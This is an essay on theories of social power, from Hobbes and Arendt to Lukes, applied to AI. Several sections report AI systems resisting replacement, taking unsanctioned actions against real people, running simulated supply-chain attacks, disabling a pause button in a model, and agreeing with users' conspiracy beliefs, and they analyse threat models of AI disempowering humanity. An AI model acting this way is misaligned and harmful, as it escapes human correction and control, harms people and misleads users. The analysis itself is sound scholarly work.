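In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) tries to fit power-to and power-over into a single formula. He finds both ideas in Thomas Hobbes. In 1640 Hobbes defined power as the excess of one man's power over another's, because equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. In 1651 he defined it as a person's means to obtain some future good. Abizadeh sides with the later definition. He thinks theorists reduce social power to power-over because they confuse power-over with power despite resistance, a confusion he traces to Weber. People also get things done because others help them, as Arendt emphasised.

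On Abizadeh's account, an agent's social power within a given social structure is the capacity to bring about outcomes O, with the assistance of agents X, despite the resistance of agents Y. Either X or Y may be empty. For example, a mayor may be able to close a street to cars with the help of the police, despite the shopkeepers' objections. If the police refuse to help, she loses this power even though the shopkeepers are no stronger.

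Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that this makes all of an agent's power social. If nobody has to help or resist, a hermit's power to chop wood seems to fit the formula. The formula also leaves out people who neither help nor resist but are affected by the outcome. If a factory pumps so much groundwater that a family's well runs dry, the family may never have known there was anything to resist. Much of the worry about AI concerns people in the family's position.

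### The argument from AI's gain to people's loss

Hobbes's 1640 definition makes power a matter of having more than someone else, so one person's gain is another's loss. A similar assumption underlies the tempting argument that people must be losing power because AI systems are gaining it. *Commoning the governance* describes power-over in much the same way, as a zero-sum game.

Bales objects that the argument uses "power" in two senses. Writers who expect AI systems to gain power mostly follow the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in a 2021 report defined power as the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. Money is an example, as are technologies for computing or generating energy. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of these, so systems with very different goals may all try to get them, a claim researchers call the instrumental convergence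 thesis. The thesis concerns power-to, because a system can get richer or build better computers without controlling anybody. But the assumption that one party's gain is another's loss is plausible only for power-over, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

To show that power-to can grow without anyone losing power, Bales imagines a researcher who develops a cure for cancer. The cure makes her rich, which lets her do more, and it makes her patients healthier, which lets them do more too.

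Other gains are more mixed. Lazar points out that image-generating AI lets people with little artistic skill make attractive pictures. It has also put artists in competition with models that can produce comparable work at a tiny fraction of the cost, sometimes after training on those artists' own pictures. Many people have gained a power-to, while some artists have become less able to make a living. The artists' loss depends on the market and isn't part of what it means for other people to become able to make pictures. A society could prevent much of it by paying artists in some other way.

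Even power-over need not disempower the people under it. Bales takes an example from Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how her team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent to this, and she uses her power to improve their skills, bring them together and further their careers. She has power over them in Dahl's sense, because they do things they wouldn't otherwise do, but it would be odd to say that she disempowers them. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* presents Allen's power-over, power-to and power-with as facets of power that presuppose one another. The example fits this view, since the players accept the coach's power over them partly to become able to win matches together.

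Bales writes at one point that power-over has a "dual nature", meaning that whenever one party is empowered, another is disempowered. Judging by the example of the coach, this seems true only of illegitimate power-over, which he calls domination. The argument that AI's gain is people's loss therefore needs two further claims: that AI systems will gain power over people as well as power-to, and that their power over people will be illegitimate.

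Power-over can also grow on both sides. If two carmakers start buying parts from each other, each becomes able to halt the other's production. Dahl's measure of power, M, rises in both directions, so the gains can't sum to zero. Bales avoids the phrase "zero-sum" partly because it requires a common measure for adding gains and losses, and nobody has one for, say, a system's new skill in chemistry and a chemist's lost job.

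### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

The argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true. People could lose power as AI systems gain it, and Bales asks how this could happen for each of the three kinds of disempowerment he distinguishes.

On domination, he stays mostly neutral about what makes power-over illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of those subject to it. He thinks that if AI systems became numerous and very capable and controlled important military and economic systems, their mere ability to control people would plausibly be domination. This is the possibility that concerns Pettit and Sparrow. He therefore concentrates on whether the systems would actually use this power.

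Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives, which includes being able to get food and shelter and form relationships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. Bales means the influence of the whole species, so rule by a single human dictator would not count as disenfranchisement. Human extinction would almost certainly disenfranchise humanity, though he mentions the odd possibility that AI systems might keep carrying out a plan people had left behind.

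These losses can occur separately. A person whose AI manager can ruin her career at will may live in a democracy where people still decide everything important. People in a prosperous civilisation run entirely by AI might be able to live very well, and so wouldn't be incapacitated, but they would be disenfranchised.

### Control and resources

Bales assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems will seek and gain much power and will have no concern for human flourishing. He then gives two arguments that people would lose power as a result. Neither argument depends on confusing power-to with power-over.

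Power over people could serve an AI system's goals in two ways. The system could use people's labour, and it could prevent them from switching it off, building a rival or interfering in other ways. Power-over would then be a means of getting or keeping power-to.

Whether this would be domination depends partly on what counts as benefiting people. Bales finds two views in Allen's work. On the first, power over someone is domination unless the holder exercises it for that person's benefit. On the second, it is not domination if the person in fact benefits. Suppose an AI system becomes rich and pays people well to build its data centres, and its only aim is to have the data centres. It dominates them on the first view but perhaps not on the second. Bales prefers the first view. He thinks that good wages may outweigh the harm of being dominated but do not remove it.

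The other argument is about resources and doesn't require AI systems to control anyone. A system that needed land, energy, factories or money might take what people depend on. As with the researcher's cure, this isn't inevitable, since a system that invented a better way of mining could leave more metal for everybody. But it could also use up the deposits that are easy to reach, or steal if stealing were easier than producing. A system could also harm people by how it used its power. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that anyone who plants trees or poisons forests decides what later generations will be able to do. In the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's extreme version of the argument, an AI system might have no feelings about people and still harm them, because they are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

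AI systems could also gain most of the influence over the future by controlling more resources, without leaving people poor. Bales imagines AI systems that leave people in control of most of the Earth's resources and use the rest of the galaxy's to build their own civilisation. They might do this because they cared a little about people, or because people had weapons that could do them too much damage if they tried to seize the Earth. People could then live well and govern themselves, but they would have no say in most of what happened. Bales leaves somewhat open whether this would be disempowerment, because he thinks the answer depends partly on whether it would be bad. The loss would at least be unusual, because people have never had any influence over the rest of the galaxy and would lose only the influence they could have had later.

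### Whether AI systems will have wide-ranging goals

Both arguments are much stronger if some AI systems have what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. A stock-trading system with the goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more labour and resources. It might treat even minor human interference as a threat because it slightly reduced the profit. A system with the goal of advising, within the next minute, whether to make a particular trade has little use for control over civilisation.

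Narrow goals don't rule out disempowerment. Bales mentions that if taking over civilisation were easy enough, a coalition of systems with modest goals might agree to do so as the simplest way for each to achieve its goal. Many systems that each took only a little could also leave people with too little. He sets this possibility aside because the interactions would need separate study. He also leaves out losses that involve no power-seeking.

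Some test results from 2026 bear on these claims, but only indirectly. AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people, GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, and other systems tried to avoid being replaced. These results support Bales's claims that AI systems can have reasons to acquire power and that people may lack the control needed to prevent it. They are much weaker evidence of how far the systems' goals extend, because an agent that breaks into a computer to finish an afternoon's task may have no use for the computer the next day.

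However, the actions against real people also suggest that a narrow goal can cause serious trouble. A system doing a limited task may gain power over people for an hour and do lasting damage with it. Some accounts would count this as domination, but it would be far from humanity losing its influence over civilisation.

### A middle range of capability

The argument about control also depends on how capable the systems are. Very weak systems couldn't gain power over people. Bales points out that very strong ones might have no reason to want it, because they could do any work better themselves and would have nothing to fear from people. The argument works best in between, in what he calls the Goldilocks zone, where systems can overpower people but still find them useful or threatening.

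If AI improves gradually, it may pass through such a range. But the range may not exist, since a system strong enough to control people might already be strong enough not to need them. The range may also be brief, in which case a system might control people for a time and later leave them alone, especially if its goals were modest. The argument about resources doesn't depend on this range. A system might drain a lake for cooling water without caring whether the people who drank from it could help or threaten it.

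The best evidence that current systems are below the range is that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges them not yet able to cause a loss of control. But AI systems improve at different rates in different abilities. Bales notes that they might be strong in the abilities needed to seize power but weak in others, and so still benefit from human labour.

People can also become useless in one role and stay useful in another. A system as good at raising donations as the one Hackenburg and colleagues tested would make canvassers largely unnecessary, but it would still need donors. An AI system that no longer needed human workers might still need people to pay for its electricity or give it legal permission to operate. Tests of skill mostly measure whether AI can do people's jobs, which is a different question from whether people are still useful.

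### Force or trade

Even a system that needed people would not necessarily coerce them. Bales compares AI systems with countries, which sometimes seize one another's goods but often buy them, because war is expensive even for the winner. An AI system that used force would risk retaliation from people, who could use whatever AI systems they still controlled. If several advanced systems were competing, people might also find allies among them. A system might therefore do better to pay people than to coerce them.

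Trade can also make war less likely, because fighting would interrupt it. But Bales cites research by the economists Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, who found that trade between two countries reduces the risk of war between them, while trade with many countries can increase it because each country then depends less on any one partner. He infers that trade might do most to keep the peace if there were only one advanced AI system. People could hope to find allies among AI systems only if there were several, but adding systems would also give each one more trading partners and so less reason to stay on good terms with people.

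People could lose power even if they traded peacefully with AI systems. Bales notes that critics see the international lenders founded at Bretton Woods, and China's Belt and Road programme of investment abroad, as ways to exercise power over other countries. AI systems might gain similar power through wages, loans or manipulation. But anyone who argues that this would disempower people has to explain how, which is harder than explaining how force would.

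GPT-6 Astra's results in cyber tests seem more relevant to the argument about resources. Breaking into a computer can be a way to take money or computing power without an open fight. If AI systems can do this cheaply, theft becomes more attractive compared with earning the money or renting the computers. How much more attractive depends on the defenders, who were absent from the hardest tests and could use AI themselves to find and fix flaws.

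Persuasion may be another alternative to force, since it requires neither threats nor payments. But its effects largely faded within months in the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues. An AI system that relied on persuasion to keep people's support might have to keep persuading them, and would compete with anyone else who used AI to persuade them of the opposite. None of these experiments compares what a system with aims of its own would gain by force, theft, trade or persuasion, so they give little reason to expect one over the others.

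### How strong the case is

Bales lists ten claims that bear on whether people would be radically disempowered. They include claims about wide-ranging goals, capability and force, as well as claims that goal-driven AI systems will outnumber people and that people will voluntarily give such systems substantial power. He does not think disempowerment requires all ten to be true, or that it would be certain if they were.

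Some of them matter more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four conditions each have an even chance of being true, independently of one another: some powerful systems have wide-ranging goals; people are still useful or threatening to them; force pays better than trade; and the resources the systems want are ones people need. For radical disempowerment, the argument about control needs the conditions about goals, usefulness or threat, and force, which gives it a chance of 1/8. The argument about resources needs those about goals and resources, which gives it a chance of 1/4. The chance that at least one argument succeeds is

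0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.5)] ≈ 0.31.

If the chance of wide-ranging goals were 10% instead of 50%, the result would fall from 31% to about 6%. If instead the chance that people were still useful or threatening fell to 10%, the result would only fall to about 26%, because the argument about resources wouldn't change. On these assumptions, evidence about the goals of AI systems would change the result much more than evidence about whether they need people. But the conditions probably aren't independent. Bales suggests, for instance, that if people and AI systems were closely enough matched for each to need or fear the other, this might favour trade over force.

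He concludes that if Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are right to expect vastly capable systems that pursue unbounded goals, the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, so "the matter remains unsettled". He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risk.

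## Whether using AI increases what people can do

AI systems such as image generators can increase people's power-to as well as their own. But the claim that AI empowers its users can mean different things. Suppose a bookkeeper used to need a day to prepare a company's accounts and now needs an hour with an AI system. She can do far more with the system than she could before, but after two years of relying on it, she may no longer be able to prepare the accounts by hand. She can also work at her new speed only as long as the provider gives her access. In Morriss's terms, she has more ableness today, but whether her ability has grown depends on whether having the system counts as an ordinary condition of her work.

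### What people can do with AI

Programming leaves detailed records, which makes it a good place to look for gains from AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.09 times as many.

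Some of this increase might have happened without AI. The researchers therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more.

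The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The standard method gave an average gain of 42%, but two methods that compared users only with colleagues who had not yet started gave about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these two methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

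A merged pull request does not always lead to software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. By the time developers had autonomous coding agents, AI had increased their commits (saved changes to code) by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

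They explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and get it to users, and AI was a poor substitute for this work. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, which is low. A standard formula for production shows what such a value implies. Let A be the work done by AI and H the work done by people, each equal to 1 at the start and, for illustration, equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

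Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises only to about 1.24. However large A becomes, Y can't exceed about 1.26 unless people do more too.

The company that He and colleagues studied had this kind of bottleneck in code review. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

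Besides bottlenecks, developers are limited by demand, because even a finished app needs users, and users have limited time. A developer who gets AI before her rivals may win users from them, but developers as a group can't gain users this way. She then has a power-to, the ability to win users from her rivals, that she would lose if they all had AI too.

Output is also an imperfect measure of what people can do. A developer who uses AI to finish her work by noon and then goes home has gained power-to, although she releases no more software. Another developer may release more only because her employer has set a target. A trial in which everyone attempts the same tasks is a more direct test.

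Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in a laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three of these tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it.

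So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. The result is compatible with the chance of finishing with AI being anywhere from a quarter to more than two and a half times the chance without it. Results on the smaller steps suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also more likely to get through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

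Models of that period beat experts on some written biology tests. But the participants had to handle cells and equipment themselves, and they struggled to get accurate answers about cloning, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial suggests that a model's test score can overstate what a person can do with the model. It is only weak evidence about what novices could do with AI now, because newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

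### What people can still do without it

The clinicians who became 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI seem to have lost some unaided ability within three months. The patients or the workload may also have changed in that time, so the drop alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Comparing them with clinicians who had not started using AI would help separate these explanations. The loss would also be smaller if the clinicians recovered their skill after a few weeks of practice than if they took years to relearn it.

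Losing a skill may not matter much if the replacement is reliable. Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. They don't consider this person disempowered, because the lost skill was not essential to seeing the world accurately or acting on her values. On Morriss's account, she has still lost an ability, one she would need if the satellite signal failed at sea. The clinicians' lost skill seems more important, since they may need it to recognise when the system is wrong as well as to work when it is down.

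Software developers need a similar skill to check code written by AI, and they may be getting less practice. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality but does not show that the developers understood the new code well enough to repair it themselves.

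*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a related pattern in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this share hardly changed. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with AI involvement. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may come mainly from a few very active people. Among contributors described as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

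These figures measure how much attention people give to code, and a developer who reads less of it may still be able to understand it when she has to. An employer could test this by switching off the AI tools for a randomly chosen group of developers and seeing how well they fix faults in code they recently approved.

### What people can do while a provider allows it

Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, offered developers models from OpenAI. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 28 August that OpenAI intended to stop supplying the models, and proposed 12 November as the final date. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The developers' skills and the models had not changed, and OpenAI's reason concerned Cursor's new owner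 rather than the developers.

According to a Reuters report by Shah and Kalia, OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker therefore gave OpenAI a chance to cut off Cursor's users that it might not otherwise have had. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but Cursor could choose an earlier end date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. The users' access thus depended on two companies that did not need their consent.

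How much a developer would lose depended on her alternatives. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that developers could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor by buying access directly from OpenAI with their own API keys. They would still depend on OpenAI, but not on its contract with Cursor. They could also move to a rival product. The company in He and colleagues' study stopped using Cursor in February 2026, after most of its developers had adopted Anthropic's Claude Code, and the company's output kept rising.

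A developer who can choose among several AI providers may depend little on any one of them but still depend heavily on having one. She or her employer also has to be able to pay. At the same company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If her employer decided this was too much and stopped paying, she would lose much the same capacity as if a provider had cut her off.

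This dependence also gives providers power-over. A company that can withdraw a tool people need can change what they do, perhaps by setting new terms that they must accept to keep using it. On Pettit's view, the company dominates them to the extent that it can use this power at will. A long notice period and good alternatives reduce that domination, even if the company never intended to cut anyone off.

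### What happens in conversations with an assistant

An assistant can also help people do things they later regret. To look for such cases, Sharma and colleagues had AI models grade conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the assistant's messages word for word. In another, the assistant agreed with users who believed they were the targets of elaborate conspiracies.

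The most common severe potential was for distorting beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. There were signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted action, such as regret over a message the assistant had drafted, in 0.018%. These last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may never return to tell the assistant. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

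In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with user ratings, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They also did this when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs. They gave a thumbs-up less often than average when there were signs, often including regret, that their judgements or actions had been distorted. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distortion became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not tell whether the assistant, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

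People's approval of an assistant is therefore poor evidence that it has empowered them. Their impressions of its usefulness can also be unreliable. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it helped.

The conversations are harder to interpret as evidence of what people can do without AI. Some users told the assistant that they couldn't make a decision or think for themselves without it. They may have lost confidence by relying on it, or turned to it because they were already struggling. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow people over time to find out which. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. Other assistants may have different effects.

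### A formal measure of power-to

Some AI researchers have tried to define people's power-to precisely enough for an AI system to increase it deliberately. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by how many different goals she could reach, and how reliably. The system doesn't need to know which goal she actually has. For each possible goal g, it estimates V(g), the probability that she would reach g if she wanted to, given her limitations and what others (including the system) are likely to do. Her power is

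W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where Σ means adding up the terms for all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. The logarithm expresses the result in bits. A person who can choose with certainty between k goals has log₂ k bits of power.

Suppose a traveller can choose between two trains, one certain to take her to Paris and the other to Rome. The sum is 1² + 1² = 2, so she has 1 bit of power. Now suppose each train is equally likely to go to either of two cities, with four cities in all. The sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, so she has 0 bits. She could end up in more cities than before, but she can't reliably get to any of them. If ζ were 1, both situations would count as 1 bit.

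The measure also distinguishes power from getting a good result. In the budget case, residents would get buses and school repairs no matter what they wanted. If each possible budget counts as one goal, the probability that residents achieve their goal is 1 for the actual budget and 0 for every other, so they have 0 bits of power over the budget.

Extra options can reduce a person's power on this measure, because people make mistakes when choosing. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, if each option serves a different goal, the best number to offer is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the option that suits her goal. If β and ζ are both 2, the best number is about six. Beyond that, her mistakes reduce her power by more than the extra options increase it.

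In a simulated grid with one robot and one person, Heitzig and Potham trained the robot to increase the power of the person, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. A workplace is far more complex, and someone would have to list the possible goals there and estimate the chance of reaching each. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) justifies a revised version of the formula more fully but leaves larger tests to a companion paper.

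The later paper makes explicit that the measure does not depend on which goals a person can reach, so, by this measure, a choice between two brands of soap adds as much power as a choice between two careers. Giving careers more weight would require somebody to decide which goals matter, and Heitzig and Potham do not want the system to make such judgements.

The measure also combines assisted and unaided ability. Suppose the bookkeeper can reach eight goals for certain with her AI system but only two without it. Her power is 3 bits as long as the system is expected to keep working, and 1 bit without it. If there is a 10% chance of losing access before she can use it, the sum is 2 × 1² + 6 × 0.9² = 6.86, and her power falls only to about 2.78 bits. The figure is the same whether the risk comes from power cuts or from a provider who can close her account at will. Pettit would not accept this,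 but Carter and Kramer might, since they think freedom depends on how likely interference is.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a system that increases W would need a further change to reduce people's dependence on it. They suggest programming it to assign a small probability to the possibility that it will later start acting at random or reducing people's power. They also found that a system that predicted it would greatly empower people might disable its own pause button, so that people could reach many goals but could not stop the system.

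## Arendt: power as people acting together

Heitzig and Potham's formula assigns each person her own amount of power. Hannah Arendt would have objected, because in her view only a group can have power, and only while its members act together. In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) applies this even to leaders. A president is "in power" because a group of people has empowered her to act in its name. If that group breaks up, she has only her own strength left.

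Arendt argued against a long tradition, including Weber, that treats power as making others do what one wants. If that were right, she thought, the greatest power would come from a gun, because people obey an armed robber at once. Dahl's M gives a robber nearly the maximum score if his demand raises the probability that his victim hands over her purse from almost 0 to almost 1. For Arendt, calling both the robber and an elected government powerful hides that the government depends on people's support rather than on a gun.

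### Power, violence and their neighbours

Arendt distinguishes power from four other things. Strength, such as a wrestler's, belongs to a single person or object, and a large enough group can always overpower it. She reserves "force" for the energy that physical or social movements release, such as a flood's. Authority is the unquestioning recognition of a person or office by those who are asked to obey. A father can lose it by beating his child or by arguing with him, because authority needs neither coercion nor persuasion. Violence relies on implements, which multiply a person's natural strength.

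Arendt argues that a government always has better weapons than its people, but that this helps it only while enough people obey, and that whether they obey depends on opinion. Suppose that crowds fill a capital and the government orders its army to clear the streets. If the soldiers obey, they can force back a crowd that has stones and a few rifles. But if they decide that the crowd is right and stay in their barracks, the government still has its tanks but nobody to drive them. The soldiers may even give the crowd their weapons, and Arendt notes that arms changed hands within hours in the Hungarian revolution. During the French unrest of 1968, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals and won their support with concessions. Arendt remarks that he would never have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

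Arendt concluded that power and violence are opposites. Governments turn to violence when they are losing power. Violence can destroy power, as when tanks disperse an unarmed crowd, but it can't create any, because frightened people may obey without giving their support. She thought Gandhi's nonviolent movement would have ended in a massacre if it had faced Stalin or Hitler.

Calling power and violence "opposites" seems too strong, because the soldiers who obeyed on Monday were also acting together. *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power* defends her distinction, accepting that the two often occur together but arguing that they are conceptually distinct, even antithetical. The weaker claim that they have different sources is enough to explain the army example, because a government can then lose people's support while keeping its weapons. Arendt thought that robot soldiers might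 one day end violence's dependence on power.

### What acting in concert requires

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt treats plurality as one condition for acting in concert. People must be equals who can understand one another, but each must also be unique, so that each has something of her own to contribute. Commuters who walk to the station at the same time every morning are not acting in concert, because that takes more than doing the same thing at the same time.

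For Arendt, to act is to begin something new. She connects action with birth, because every newcomer can start something nobody could have predicted. Suppose a company stops running buses to a village, and a resident proposes that the villagers run a minibus themselves. She has to speak, both to explain her plan and to show the others who is asking them to join. Arendt writes that without speech there would be "performing robots" instead of people acting. The others may object or change the plan, and the village may end up sharing cars instead. Arendt thought action almost never achieves its original purpose, because it always affects people with their own wills and intentions.

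The power that arises in a meeting would end with the meeting if nothing kept the group together. Promises can do that. If twelve residents each promise to drive on certain days, they can rely on one another between meetings.

These conditions make it doubtful that AI systems could have power in Arendt's sense. If copies of one model ran a thousand power stations and acted in unison, there would be many of them, but it isn't obvious that they would have plurality. In the grid case, the system's control over the switches seems closer to what she calls an implement. Arendt thinks implements can do enormous damage without any power behind them, so the system could still do harm.

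### Groups that could act but have not

Arendt seems to contradict herself about unused power. She writes that people can't store power for emergencies as they can weapons, and that it "exists only in its actualization". Taken literally, this would commit Morriss's exercise fallacy. But she also calls power a potential, and points out that the German word *Macht* comes from *mögen* and *möglich* ("may" and "possible"), not from *machen* ("to make"). In *On Violence*, Arendt describes large university classes that had voted for normal teaching but let a few students disrupt it. She says the majority refused to use its power, which implies it had some.

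Comparing two riverside villages may help to reconcile these remarks. In one, forty residents have formed a flood brigade. They meet every month and know whom to call, although the river hasn't flooded since they began. In the other, the residents are just as numerous and fit but know one another only by sight. Arendt says that power is what people keep alive by remaining organised after a moment of action has passed. The brigade therefore has power before it has fought a flood, while the other village has only the possibility of power, which exists wherever people live close together.

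Morriss could accept most of this. In his terms, the brigade has the ableness to hold back a flood. The other villagers lack that ableness, and they have the ability only if being organised counts as an ordinary condition for them. The two accounts seem to differ most over what happens to a power that nobody uses. Morriss thinks a power can last unused, as sugar's solubility does, but Arendt thinks power passes away if people do not actualise it. The brigade will lose its power if its members stop meeting. This doesn't refute Morriss, because some capacities, such as a violinist's, fade without practice.

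To find out whether a group has power in Arendt's sense, a researcher would have to learn whether its members still talk to and trust one another. She would learn much less from counting them. Arendt writes in one book that power always needs numbers, and in the other that a small, well-organised group can rule a populous empire almost indefinitely. Both can be true if numbers add to power only when people are organised. Arendt also notes that governments that have lost their power can last a long time because nobody tests them. Like Morriss, she therefore thinks a quiet period is poor evidence of who has power.

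People face the collective action problem when they have to turn the possibility of power into actual power. Arendt calls the students who watched the disruption latent allies of the disrupters. But like the tenants with damp flats, each student may have wanted the disruption to end and left the effort to the others. If so, the majority had not yet formed a power that it could refuse to use. The students could have met beforehand and promised to stand up together, though this would have worked only if each expected the others to keep their word.

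### Habermas on strategy and structure

In a 1976 essay on Arendt's concept of power, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas reads her as saying that power comes from speech in which people seek agreement as an end in itself. He objects that this leaves out strategic action, in which people try to get their way by influencing opponents. Arendt treats such action, of which war is the clearest example, as essentially unpolitical. But parties also act strategically when they compete for votes, as unions do when they bargain over pay, and it would be odd to call an election campaign unpolitical.

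Arendt accepts that governments use their power to achieve goals. But she claims that people must form a group before the group can have goals, so a union's members have to come together before they can bargain. Strategic action could then use power that arose in another way. This is a good reply about where power comes from, but it doesn't explain which of two well-organised groups will prevail when they want incompatible things.

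Habermas also complains that Arendt neglects structural constraint, meaning social arrangements that prevent people from discussing their situation even though nobody openly silences them. Suppose an agency sends each of its night cleaners to a different building, so they never meet. Arendt can explain why the cleaners have no power, because she holds that anyone isolated from others is powerless. She also observes that most people, from slaves in antiquity to employees today, do not live in the public space where power arises. But she has less to say about why the cleaners remain apart or who benefits from it. Her account of tyranny explains isolation by fear and suspicion, but the agency's rota isolates the cleaners without frightening anyone.

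The Hannah Arendt Center's *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013) reports another of Habermas's objections, that Arendt takes refuge in the idea of a contract because power as she describes it would otherwise vanish. It replies that he overlooks the difference between a promise and a contract, and that an agreement helps hold a group together for a time without giving a ruler a store of power to use at will. The residents' promise to drive the minibus, for example, does not give anyone power that would last if they all stopped turning up.

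Kenney (1991), in *Habermas y el concepto de poder en la obra de Arendt*, argues that Habermas's interpretation of Arendt rests on fundamental misunderstandings. That interpretation does seem to make agreement too important. For Arendt, speech also reveals how people differ, and the villagers can run a minibus together while disagreeing about why it matters. Flynn explains that Habermas borrowed the concept of "communicative power" from Arendt for his own theory of democracy, reformulated it, and held that all political power derives from the communicative power of citizens.

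### Lukes on conflict

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes groups Arendt with the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who tied power to authority and the pursuit of collective goals. Lukes grants that their definitions are rationally defensible, but he objects that Arendt and Parsons redefine "power" to support their own theories, in a way that leaves out people's power over others. He thinks this removes the main reason for studying power, which is to understand how some people secure the compliance of others by overcoming or averting their opposition.

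By Lukes's definition in that book, one person exercises power over another when the effect she has on him goes against his interests. If people affect one another by cooperating and their interests do not conflict, he calls this influence, not power. He claims that everything Arendt wants to say about cooperation can be said in these terms. But "influence" describes how the villagers affect one another when they organise the minibus, and leaves out the way of getting to town that they have gained together. His definition also excludes the honourable basketball coach, whose power over her players serves their interests.

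Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, finds that nearly everyone in the debate Lukes had joined associated power only with conflict. He argues that a zero-sum view, in which one side's gain must be another's loss, can't explain democratic competition, where rival parties try to defeat each other while keeping to shared rules. Arendt, by contrast, holds that people can divide power without reducing it, and that checks and balances can even generate more of it, as long as they don't end in stalemate. Read considers her theory "insightful but flawed".

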